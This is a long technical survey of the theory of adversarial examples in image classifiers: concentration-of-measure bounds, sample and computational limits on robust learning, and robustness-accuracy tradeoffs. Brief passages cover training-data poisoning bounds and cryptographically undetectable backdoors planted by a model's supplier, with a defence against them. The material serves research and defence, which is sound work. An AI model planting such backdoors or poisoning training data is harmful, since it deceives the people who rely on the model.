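A theorem that holds for any model, linear or not, explains part of this pattern. At least half of the noisy copies lie within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. This doesn't guarantee an error near the clean image. If a CIFAR-10 model erred on exactly those copies more than 5.54 from the original, it would fail on about half of all noisy copies, yet the original would have no error within 5.54. Errors in real networks don't seem to be arranged like that. In the five models that Ford and colleagues compared with the theorem, the distances from noisy images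 to errors were near the maximum the theorem allows.

A defence therefore can't push errors far from noisy images unless it makes almost no mistakes on those images. With σ = 0.1, doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 requires reducing the error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million. Ford and colleagues recommend testing defences on random noise as well as on attacks. They found that this test could distinguish a real improvement from a defence that only deprives the attacker of a useful gradient.

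### What the general theorems assume

The theorems about spheres and noise are cases of *concentration of measure*, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. Two groups used it in 2018 to prove much broader results, but they defined a successful attack differently.

Suppose the garage receiver has stored the counter 7 and receives a 6. The correct answer is no. If an adversary flips one bit to turn the 6 into a 14, a perfect receiver will correctly answer yes. This attack succeeds if the adversary only has to change the answer, but not if the new answer has to be wrong. A perfect program never gives a wrong answer, but any program that answers yes to some inputs and no to others has inputs on which a small change alters the answer. For photographs the two definitions of success usually agree, because a change too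 small to see does not turn a dog into a cat.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, compare the model's answer with the class of the original input, so their theorem covers perfect classifiers too. They treat an image of n numbers between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. The theorem has three assumptions: the model assigns some class to every point of the cube, it assigns the class in question to at most half of the cube, and the images of that class have a probability density that never exceeds some finite value U. If the class were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1. Let ε be the largest distance by which the adversary may move that point. Then a random image from the class is either already misclassified or within ε of a different answer, with probability at least:

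- 1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

If U = 1 and ε = 1, this comes to 99.3% in any number of dimensions. In a cube with 3,072 dimensions, a change of size 1 is tiny compared with the distance between two random points, which is typically about 23. If the adversary spreads the change evenly, each coordinate moves by 0.018, less than 5 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

But U is enormous for any class that occupies a small part of the cube. If the images of some class used only half the range of each number, they would occupy 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The formula would then give a positive probability only for changes larger than 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points.

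Shafahi and colleagues recognised this and showed that adding dimensions does not in itself make robustness harder to achieve. They considered enlarging the images in MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. They proved that the change needed to defeat every possible classifier then grows by exactly the factor b, as do the distances between the images. Ordinary classifiers nevertheless became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which must be a fault of their training. For adversarially trained classifiers, each doubling of the image width doubled the change they could withstand, as the theorem predicts. A classifier for CIFAR-10 was far easier to fool than one for digits enlarged to about the same number of dimensions. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which gives them a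 smaller U. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the adversary and how one measures a change.

The other theorem, from *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018), counts only wrong answers, so it requires an error rate above zero. It covers any space with a probability distribution and a distance. Let α(b) be the largest share of the probability that can lie more than b away from a set containing at least half of it. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly towards zero as b grows. The theorem is that if a model's error rate exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

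To prove this by contradiction, suppose that at least half of the inputs lie more than b from every error, and call them safe. Since the safe inputs make up at least half of the space, at most a share α(b) of the space is more than b away from them. The errors make up a larger share than that, so some error must be within b of a safe input, which contradicts the definition of safe. Applying the same bound to the inputs within b of an error, which make up more than half of the space, extends the result to nearly all inputs.

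This applies to spheres, to normal distributions and to any input made of many independent parts. If an input has n independent parts and distance is the number of parts changed, the share of inputs more than b changes away from an error is at most e^(−b²/n)/μ, where μ is the error rate. For example, if an input consists of 10,000 random bits and the error rate is 1%, an adversary who can flip 300 bits can reach an error from at least 98.8% of inputs. The guarantee is weak for small inputs. In the garage example, which has 40 bits and an error rate of one in a million, the formula guarantees that an adversary can reach a tie from half of all pairs only if the adversary can flip 25 bits, although ten are enough.

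Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same inequality to training data, treating each example as one part. Suppose a developer draws a million examples at random, and a deterministic training procedure has a 1% chance of producing a model with a particular flaw. An adversary who sees the whole training set can raise that chance to at least 98.8% by replacing at most 3,000 examples with other correctly labelled ones. The theorem guarantees that suitable replacements exist, but not that anyone can find them with a reasonable amount of computation.

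### When an approximate score gives exact answers

A theorem about wrong answers doesn't apply to a network whose error rate is exactly zero, and Gilmer and colleagues trained such a network on the spheres. It rotates the input, squares each of the 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. If the total exceeds 1, it answers "outer sphere".

The network can separate the two spheres without measuring length correctly, which would require all its coefficients to be equal. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so their weighted total can't exceed the largest coefficient. On the outer sphere they add up to 1.69, so the weighted total is at least 1.69 times the smallest coefficient. The network therefore gets every point of both spheres right if all its coefficients lie between 1/1.69 (about 0.59) and 1. After training on 50 million points,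 all 500 coefficients were in that range.

The same network trained on only 1 million points also made no errors in 20 million tests, but more than 300 of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. An estimate based on the coefficients put its error rate at one in a hundred billion or less. On a typical point, the coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low.

A simplified case shows how this helps an adversary. Suppose half of the coefficients are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4. A typical point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group, so its total is about 0.8 and the network classifies it correctly. The network errs only if the total exceeds 1, which requires more than three quarters of the squared length to be in the first group. About one random point in 10¹⁷ meets this condition. But an adversary can make a typical point meet it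 by moving the point 15 degrees around the sphere, a distance of 0.26.

A network can even ignore much of its input and still pass any feasible test. According to Gilmer and colleagues, a network of this kind for spheres in 2,000 dimensions could ignore 62% of the coordinates and have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴. When they started training from a network whose coefficients were all within the range permitted for perfect accuracy, its average loss kept falling, but after about 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. The usual training objective rewards a network for becoming more confident on average, even if it loses perfect accuracy in the process.

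Approximation alone does not imply wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer depends on whether a true score is above or below a threshold, and on every possible input the true score is at least m away from that threshold. This distance m is the *margin*. If a model's score differs from the true score by less than m on every input, the two scores are always on the same side of the threshold, so the model's answers are all correct. The network that Berner and colleagues fitted was off by 0.19 at worst, so with a margin of 0.2, every decision would have been right.

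The argument requires a limit on the score's largest error, and a test on random inputs can't establish one. The margin may also be very small. In the garage, the true score is the difference between the two counters, which can be more than a million in either direction. The best threshold is only 0.5 from the nearest whole numbers, so a learned score would have to be accurate to about one part in two million everywhere. If inputs can change gradually from one class to another, as a curve that crosses itself can change into one that doesn't, there is no margin unless the threat model excludes the borderline cases.

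### Do photographs fit the theorems?

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether their limit could hold for real images by placing errors as far from the MNIST images as they could. Unlike points on a sphere, handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others. The researchers found the direction of greatest variation and counted the 1% of images farthest along it as errors. The average distance from an image to this region was 6.59. A theorem about every model with a 1% error rate must also hold for a model with these errors, so it can't guarantee an average distance below 6.59.

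Trained networks did not come near this. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7%, and the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3. An adversarially trained network had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but the average distance was about 5.0, so the location of the errors clearly mattered more than their number. An error region constructed in a direction in which the digits hardly vary contained only 0.01% of images but was just 0.084 away on average.

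Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. Using a sample of images, they search among regions of a simple shape for one that contains a given share of the data and that the adversary can reach from as few other images as possible. They prove that the result approaches the true limit as the sample grows and the shapes become more complex. In most of the settings they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best defended classifiers were much less robust than the limit allows, so concentration of measure can't fully explain their weakness. The regions show only that errors could be where the adversary can reach them from few images, and no one has a training procedure that puts them there.

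In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that a robust classifier can exist only if most of the data in at least one class occupy a tiny volume. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as a model that always answers "dog" when nearly all the pictures show dogs. They scale the inputs to fit in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 and let the adversary move each one by up to ε. The volume must then be at most a constant times e^(−nε), which is about 10⁻¹³³ times that constant for 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1. This is because a robust classifier's safe inputs must be at least ε inside the region it assigns to their class, and in many dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface.

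Confining each class to a small volume doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that one exists if the classes occupy regions more than 2ε apart. It gives the same answer everywhere within ε of each region. Their proof allows some overlap, which adds to the share of inputs an adversary can attack. This doesn't contradict Shafahi and colleagues, because concentrating a class in a small region makes U so large that their guarantee is vacuous. Pal and colleagues also cite human vision as evidence that natural images allow robust classification. Whether a learner can find such a classifier, and from how many examples, is a separate problem.

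In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested these ideas on larger images in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the model had to attribute to one of ten generators. For each class, they estimated the volume of a box just large enough to hold its images. They had too few images, so they added flipped, rotated and cropped copies, which makes the estimates rough. For the seeds, the average side of the box was about 45% of the full range at 32 × 32 pixels and 5% at 96 × 96. With volumes that small, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues would guarantee an adversarial example only if an attacker could change the numbers in an image by an average squared amount of about 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. The attacks in the study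 needed less than 0.001.

The data therefore meet the small-volume condition of Pal and colleagues, more easily as resolution increases, but nobody can check the separation condition on real photographs. If robustness depended only on volume, larger images should have been safer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, using four designs, four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and four approaches to defence, one of which was no defence. They measured the average squared change to the numbers in an image needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Even for the most robust network at each resolution, this average fell between the lowest and highest resolutions, by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures.

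The total change did not fall; for food, it rose from 1.97 to 5.22, because the larger images have 39 times as many numbers. But if the extra pixels had only repeated the old ones, as in the enlarged digits, the total would have risen to 12.3. By that standard, the larger images were more than twice as easy to attack. Forcing the network to give a particular wrong answer took a change only about 1.5 to 2 times as large, on average, as getting any wrong answer.

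This result weakens concentration of measure as an explanation for why networks are vulnerable on real images, but it confirms that they are vulnerable. The study can't show whether the geometry, the data or the networks cause this. It measured only trained networks, so it doesn't rule out a robust classifier for the same images.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, October 2026) offers a mathematical framework but no experiments and no new limit on robustness. The framework distinguishes how much of the data lies within a given distance of a point where the model's answer changes from whether a particular attack can find such a point. An attack that follows a misleading slope may miss a nearby error. In all of these experiments, the nearest errors may therefore be closer than the ones the searches found.

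Huang also derives how the vulnerable share of the data grows when the adversary's budget increases slightly. In the simplest regular case, the newly vulnerable share is proportional to the increase. If the vulnerability instead spreads from a single point in data that vary in ten dimensions, doubling the increase multiplies that share by about 1,000. A model's accuracy at one budget may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy at a slightly larger one.

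## Can a robust model be learned where one exists?

Even if a classifier that withstands every permitted change exists, a developer may not be able to find it. There may be too few training examples, the search may take too long, or the developer may have chosen a class of models too small to include it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, also list a more hopeful possibility, that attempts so far have failed because nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Theorems from 2026 suggest that a shortage of examples matters much less than it once seemed to. Long searches and overly small model classes are real obstacles in specially constructed tasks, but nobody has shown that they are obstacles for photographs.

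Most of this work measures success by *robust error*, the share of ordinary inputs for which an adversary can find a permitted version that the model gives an answer other than the original's correct label.

### Where robust training fails and a vote succeeds

Suppose a developer has a fixed class of models and picks the one with the lowest robust error on the training examples. Adversarial training tries to do this, but in practice its search for damaging changes may miss some. Below, "robust training" means the exact version, which is easier to study.

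For ordinary errors, the corresponding method is to pick the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. With enough examples, this works for any class with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs on which the models can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3 because they can split three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't split any four points in all sixteen ways.

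Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that the recipe can fail for robust error even when the VC dimension is 1. A small version of their construction has 300 inputs, so far apart that the adversary cannot turn one into another. Every model in the class answers no at 100 weak spots, each close to a different one of the 300 inputs, and yes everywhere else. There is one model for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two models share a weak spot. The real data consist of 200 of the inputs, all with the correct answer yes. One model has all its weak spots near the other 100 inputs, so a perfectly robust model exists.

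Suppose the developer sees 100 different examples. Robust training rejects every model with a weak spot near any of them. Each remaining model has its weak spots near 100 of the 200 unseen inputs. Half of those unseen inputs belong to the real data, but the developer cannot tell from the examples which half. The chosen model will on average have 50 weak spots near real inputs, a robust error of 25%. No other method that must return a single model from the class does better. More examples would solve this small case, but Montasser and colleagues combined constructions of every size into one class, for which no number of examples is enough.

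A majority vote of any three models from the class solves the problem. At each weak spot, one model outputs no and the other two outvote it, so the majority is right everywhere. Methods confined to the class cannot find this majority vote because it is not itself a member of the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that for every class with a finite VC dimension and every adversary, some vote of this kind succeeds. However, their guarantee could require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the VC dimension.

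### What robustness costs in examples

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, removed that exponential cost in September 2026. Votes fail when the voters share their mistakes, as the combined image detectors did, so the method trains each voter on a different part of the data. If the class contains a perfectly robust model, it works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each training example and keep the example if the coin lands heads.
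2. Run robust training on the examples kept.
3. Repeat with fresh coin tosses to get many models.
4. Give a new input the answer that most of the models give.
5. To guard against an unlucky sample, build such a vote from the first quarter of the data, then another each time one more example is added, and let the majority of these votes decide.

The proof sets aside one training example and builds the vote from the rest. The example is *fooled* if the adversary can then change it so that the vote gets it wrong. In that case, at least half of the models trained without the example must be wrong about the changed version. Every model trained with the example is right about that version, because robust training fits the example together with all its permitted changes. So if a model is wrong about the changed version, the coin toss must have left the example out of its training.

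Let q be the number of fooled examples and d the VC dimension. A count shows that at least one in 16 of the possible coin-toss selections produces a model that is wrong about a fifth or more of the q changed inputs. A class with VC dimension d can make at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of mistakes on q inputs, so some single pattern must come from a fair share of the selections. Yet any pattern with q/5 mistakes requires q/5 particular coins to land tails, which happens with probability 2^(−q/5). Together these give:

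- 2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d

The left side grows much faster than the right, so the inequality fails once q exceeds 60d. An adversary can therefore fool the model on at most 60d training examples, however large the training set is. A new input is in the same position as an example set aside, so with m examples the expected robust error is at most about 60d/m. With a VC dimension of 100 and a million examples, this bound is about 0.6%.

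The final vote in step 5 has a robust error of at most C · (d + ln(1/δ))/m with probability 1 − δ, where C is a fixed number. Ordinary learning has a bound of the same form, and no method can improve on that bound by more than a constant factor. Robust learning therefore needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning to guarantee the same error on every distribution. The same holds when no model in the class is perfectly robust and the learner only has to come close to the best one. For that case, Hanneke and Shaeiri replace the simple majority with a threshold they choose using held-out examples.

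Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently proved the result for classes with a perfectly robust model, and published it slightly earlier, in August. He also trains models on random parts of the data and takes their vote, but draws the examples with replacement and uses a different proof.

Montasser also showed that the number of models in the vote need only be proportional to the *dual VC dimension*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and models exchanged. Using every possible selection, as the proof above does, would take 2^m training runs. For linear classifiers the dual VC dimension is about the same as the VC dimension d, but for some classes it is 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 when d is 10. Montasser proved that for those classes no learner can succeed with fewer runs if it can access the class only through robust training,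 even with unlimited examples. Ordinary learning needs a vote of only three models to achieve the best possible rate. Robust learning can therefore require a lot of computation even when it needs few examples, although the runs are independent and can take place at the same time.

These results don't yet show how to train large neural networks to be robust. The VC dimension of such networks is typically at least on the order of their number of parameters, so the bound is useful only when there are far more examples than parameters. The theorem also assumes exact robust training. Single adversarially trained networks often have low robust error on their training data but high robust error on new inputs, and Hanneke and Shaeiri propose testing whether a vote among several such networks does better.

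### Why other results look worse

In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues described a task in which learning a robust classifier takes much more data than learning one that is only accurate. The task is to tell apart two round clouds of points in n dimensions. A single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a classifier that also withstands a small change to every coordinate takes a number of examples that grows roughly with √n. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55.

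This is compatible with the new theorem, which compares the hardest distribution for ordinary learning with the hardest one for robust learning. Linear classifiers in n dimensions have a VC dimension of n + 1, so in the hardest case they need on the order of n examples with or without an adversary. The two clouds are exceptionally easy for ordinary learning. An adversary makes them harder, but not as hard as the worst case, and Bubeck and colleagues showed that on the order of n examples are enough to learn them robustly.

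*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) reaches a bleaker conclusion because it uses a stricter definition, under which the model must match the target function on every input the adversary can reach. Suppose the correct rule is either "copy the first bit" or "copy the second bit", and the two bits are equal in all real data. No number of examples can show which rule is correct, and for ordinary inputs it doesn't matter. But once an adversary flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and any answer the model gives is wrong under one of them. If each rule is equally likely to be correct, the expected robust error is at least 50%.

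Under Hanneke and Shaeiri's definition, both rules have a robust error of 100%, because flipping the bit that a rule copies changes the rule's answer. Their theorem guarantees a robust error close to that of the best model in the class, so the guarantee is vacuous here.

Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, under their definition, only trivial classes of rules can be learned robustly when an adversary can flip even one bit, unless the learner knows something about the distribution of inputs. Robust learning can be hard even when all inputs are equally likely. Suppose each input is 1,000 random bits, and the correct answer is yes only if 40 particular bits are all 1. This happens about once in a trillion inputs, so a million examples will almost certainly all have the answer no, and the learner cannot tell from them which bits matter. More than half of all inputs have at least 20 of those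 40 bits set to 1, so an adversary who can flip 20 bits can turn any of these into an input whose correct answer is yes. For rules of this type, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that robust learning is possible if the number of flips grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, and that beyond this it requires an unmanageable number of examples.

### A low robust error is still an average

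Even the favorable results about data concern an average over ordinary inputs. A robust error of 0.6% means that about one ordinary input in 167 has an error within the adversary's reach. This may be acceptable if the adversary cannot choose the starting input. An adversary who can choose it can collect a thousand ordinary inputs, and with probability 99.8% at least one will be vulnerable.

Ten times as much data reduces the bound tenfold, but the bound never reaches zero. Robust error is still an expected loss, because it takes the maximum loss over the permitted changes to each input and then averages over the inputs. It also doesn't account for an attacker who can submit an input that is not close to any ordinary one.

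### Robust models that nobody can find

Finding a robust model can take few examples but an infeasible amount of computation. Bubeck and colleagues showed that if one of N candidate models is robust, the number of examples needed to pick a good one grows only with the logarithm of N, so doubling the number of candidates adds a fixed number of examples. But their method tests every candidate, and there may be exponentially many.

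They then built a task where no shortcut seems to exist. The data look like plain Gaussian noise in almost every direction. In a few hidden directions the two classes are far apart, but their averages, spreads and many higher statistics match those of the noise. A robust classifier has to find these directions. A simple linear rule classifies the same data accurately without finding them, but it is fragile. They proved that, to learn a robust classifier, any *statistical-query* algorithm, which learns only from averages over the data and not from individual examples, needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Gradient descent and most other common methods are of this kind. Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for other algorithms too, but could not prove it.

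The same researchers, with Yin Tat Lee, based a second construction on cryptography. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) explains and strengthens it. Suppose each input has 2,001 bits. In one class, the first bit is 1 and the rest are random. In the other, the first bit is 0 and the rest come from a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no feasible test can distinguish from true randomness. An ordinary learner quickly learns to classify inputs by their first bit. But if an adversary sets that bit to 0 in every input, the learner has to tell random strings from pseudorandom ones, which the generator's design makes infeasible.

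However, the generator has a secret key, and anyone who holds it can tell the strings apart. A fast, robust classifier therefore exists, with the key built in, but no feasible amount of training will produce it.

That classifier can cope with only a few changed bits, because it has to try undoing every combination of changes. Five flips among 2,000 bits give about 265 trillion combinations. Degwekar and colleagues avoided this limit by using error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that the original message can be recovered after some bits change. In their version, the robust classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of all the bits and is still infeasible to learn. They also constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run, so finding it would not help.

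Degwekar and colleagues proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is infeasible, the task can be used to build a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. One-way functions are the basis of secret-key encryption, and such tasks with some further natural properties would also give a form of public-key encryption. The researchers would be surprised if a natural task such as classifying photographs yielded cryptography. They therefore suggest that if an efficient robust classifier exists for a natural task, it can also be found efficiently, and that researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

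This argument rests on plausibility, and the paper acknowledges a gap in it. Its definition of "infeasible to learn" requires one efficient adversary that reduces every learnable classifier to guessing. A natural task could be hard in a weaker sense, such as needing different attacks for different classifiers or having a robust error of 20% instead of 50%, without providing any cryptography.

Computational hardness could also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) considers whether a classifier could have adversarial examples that no feasible attack can find. Concentration of measure would then do no practical harm. But Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already shown that when inputs consist of many independent parts, an attacker can efficiently find adversarial examples by changing only a small fraction of the parts.

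### A robust learner for Gaussian data

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan gave evidence for the optimistic view in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (November 2026). Their inputs follow a standard normal distribution in n dimensions. They describe a classifier's robustness by a number K such that, for every distance r, at most a fraction Kr of inputs lie within r of its decision boundary. For a flat boundary through the centre of the data, K is about 0.8, so an adversary who can move inputs by 0.01 can change the answer for about 0.8% of them. More complicated boundaries have a larger K.

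An established method fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies an input as positive when the polynomial is above some threshold. The resulting classifier can match the accuracy of the best classifier with a given K, but its boundary may twist so much that a large share of inputs lie very close to it. A natural remedy is to penalise the polynomial when its value varies a lot within distance r of an example, but finding a polynomial's highest and lowest values in such a region is intractable in general.

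Lange and colleagues avoid that calculation by adding a variable, a. They look for a polynomial Q(x, a) such that Q(x, 0) predicts the label of x, while Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) are upper and lower limits on the predictions for all inputs within r of x. To make the limits valid, they require Q to increase with a at least as fast as it can change in any direction of x. Suppose we move from x to an input y while steadily reducing a from r to 0. If the distance from x to y is at most r, any increase in Q from moving towards y is no larger than the decrease from reducing a. Q(y, 0) therefore cannot exceed Q(x, r), and the same reasoning gives the lower limit.

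The search then minimises the prediction error while keeping the average gap between the limits small. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. An adversary can change the answer for x only if the threshold lies between the two limits, which is rare when the average gap is small. The full algorithm has to relax the condition on Q slightly, smooth the result and combine several thresholds. An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed using the extra variable.

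The fraction of inputs within r of the resulting classifier's boundary is at most a constant times Kr. The classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best classifier with the given K by at most γ, which the user chooses. If Kr is no more than about γ, the running time is roughly n^(K²/γ²), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms that holds even without the robustness requirement. For larger r, the exponent rises to about K²/γ⁴.

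The algorithm is "efficient" only in a technical sense. With a flat boundary, 100 dimensions and γ = 0.1, the formula gives about 100⁶⁴ steps, which no computer could perform. Most of that running time comes from having to compete with every classifier with the given K, and robustness adds little. The result also depends on the Gaussian assumption, or a similar one. For arbitrary data, learning the same class can require exponentially many examples, since one can place exponentially many points far apart and label each at random. This is consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem, because such a class has an enormous VC dimension.

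The algorithm may also help against a supplier who tampers with a model. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that whoever trains a classifier can plant a *backdoor*, a secret way of altering inputs slightly to control the answer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect the backdoor. Lange and colleagues point out that a buyer can get around this by having the suspect classifier label fresh Gaussian points and using the algorithm to train a replacement on those labels. For most inputs, no small change will alter the replacement's answer, whatever the supplier did. But the replacement will reproduce the original's useful behaviour only if the original was close to some robust classifier.

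### Networks that are too small

A developer usually fixes the size of a network before training it. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) constructed tasks for which some network is both accurate and stable, meaning that small changes to the data do not alter its answers. But with enough data, no network of the size fixed in advance has both properties, so no training method can succeed.

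In these tasks, the correct answer depends only on the first coordinate, and it switches between yes and no increasingly often as that coordinate approaches zero. The data points lie in successive bands between these switches, so their correct answers alternate too. The second coordinate of each data point is zero if the answer is no and a tiny positive number if it is yes, so a small network can classify every point correctly by multiplying that coordinate by a huge factor. An adversary can fool this network by changing the tiny number to zero.

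Without that clue, the network has to follow the alternation along a line. Suppose it has one hidden layer of 100 *rectified linear units*, a common type of artificial neuron whose output is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. Along the line, the network's output consists of at most 101 straight pieces, so it can cross the threshold between yes and no at most 101 times. Classifying 1,000 alternating points correctly would take 999 crossings, so the network must get at least 449 of them wrong. A larger network could follow every alternation, but a network of any fixed size will misclassify some points if there are enough of them.

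Adversarial training cannot remove this obstacle, but its practical significance is limited for two reasons. First, the stable network is not very stable, because the bands become extremely narrow. With the first 1,000 points, the guaranteed distance to a change in the correct answer is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Second, the amount of data needed grows quickly with depth. It is proportional to the product of the layer widths, each increased by one, with the whole product raised to the power 1.5. This value is about a million for two hidden layers of 100 units and about 10³⁰ for ten such layers. The theorem therefore does not explain why deep networks trained on ordinary data sets are fragile.

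Bastounis and colleagues also proved that for some training sets, no algorithm that reads the data to finite precision can reliably compute the outputs of a nearly optimal network, even though such a network exists. A randomised algorithm fails about half the time or more. A proof that a good network exists therefore doesn't guarantee that a program can produce it.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a more general estimate of the size needed. Suppose there are m examples in n dimensions, scaled to have a length of about 1, and their labels contain some random noise. If a model with p adjustable parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, then its steepest slope L satisfies, apart from constant and logarithmic factors:

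- L ≥ √(mn/p)

The argument compares the probability that one smooth function fits the noise with the number of functions the model can represent. In concentrated data, a function with a gentle slope takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the probability that a given function with slope L matches the noise in m labels is roughly e^(−mn/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to match only if p is at least about mn/L², which rearranges to the formula.

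CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so mn is about 154 million. A network with 1.5 million parameters would therefore need a slope of at least about 10 somewhere, which means its score can change from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.2. Using 154 million parameters would allow a slope of about 1. Fitting the labels without regard to smoothness takes only about 50,000 parameters, one per example.

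The requirement for photographs may be much lower, because they do not vary independently in all 3,072 directions. If 100 directions were enough to describe them, the figure would be 5 million. The law also concerns the steepest slope anywhere, not the share of inputs that an adversary can attack, and a large enough network may still learn a steep function. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a vote may be another way to supply the extra size, because it combines many models, but they have not proved that the two are equivalent.

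### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Even with enough data, computing power and parameters, developers might have to choose between a robust model and an accurate one. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) describes a task where this choice is unavoidable. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and points to the correct answer 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, say 900, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.1 if the answer is yes and −0.1 if it is no.

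A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 900 gives the right answer 99.87% of the time. An adversary who can move every feature by 0.2 can make the weak features of a yes look exactly like those of a no, which reduces the average's accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under this attack, because a shift of 0.2 cannot turn +1 into −1.

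No classifier for this problem can be both highly accurate on ordinary inputs and robust to attack. To be right more than 95% of the time on ordinary inputs, it has to follow the weak features when they contradict the strong one, and the adversary can always create that contradiction. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability s and a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs is at most δ, its accuracy under attack is at most δ · s/(1 − s). With s = 0.95, any classifier that is right at least 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

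The conflict arises because the two classes overlap. After the attack, the weak features of a yes are real evidence for a no, so even a perfect statistician would change the answer. Lange and colleagues also study classes that may touch or overlap. They show that efficient learning adds almost no further conflict for Gaussian data, because their algorithm comes close to the accuracy of the best robust classifier. A fragile classifier could still be more accurate than any robust one, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

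Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that common image data sets are not like this, because their images of different classes are more than twice as far apart as the adversary can move an input (the condition that Pal and colleagues later used). A classifier that picks the nearest class would therefore be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on these data sets. Yang and colleagues found that any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks on this data set usually change each value by at most 0.031, so the separation is more than three times what robustness requires.

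They concluded that robust image classifiers lose accuracy because the training methods either fail to make the model smooth enough or fail to make it perform as well on new images. The measurements support this for the images in the data set, but they cannot show that all possible photographs are as well separated. The nearest-class rule doesn't directly help a developer, because it requires knowing every image in each class. If it is applied to the training images alone, it is robust around those images but often wrong about new ones.

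## Why do trained networks err on inputs that people find easy?

The distances that Yang and colleagues measured allow an image classifier to be both accurate and robust, but ordinary training does not find one that is. One possible reason is that every approximation has errors somewhere, and attackers are good at finding them. Another is that training rewards a network for matching labels, whether it uses ears and tails or a faint pattern of pixels that nobody would notice. If the reward is the cause, a different reward should change which inputs the network gets wrong, even if it can't remove every error.

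### Patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain many such faint patterns and that attacks work by manipulating them. They define a *feature* as any function that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks. Suppose the correct label y is +1 or −1, and each feature f averages zero over all the data. Then:

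- f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive
- f is robustly useful if this average stays positive even after an adversary makes the most damaging permitted change to every input

A *non-robust feature* helps predict the correct label, but not once an adversary makes small changes to the input. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task are an example, because a shift of 0.2 reverses the label they indicate. Ordinary training doesn't avoid such features, because they reduce its loss as well as any others do.

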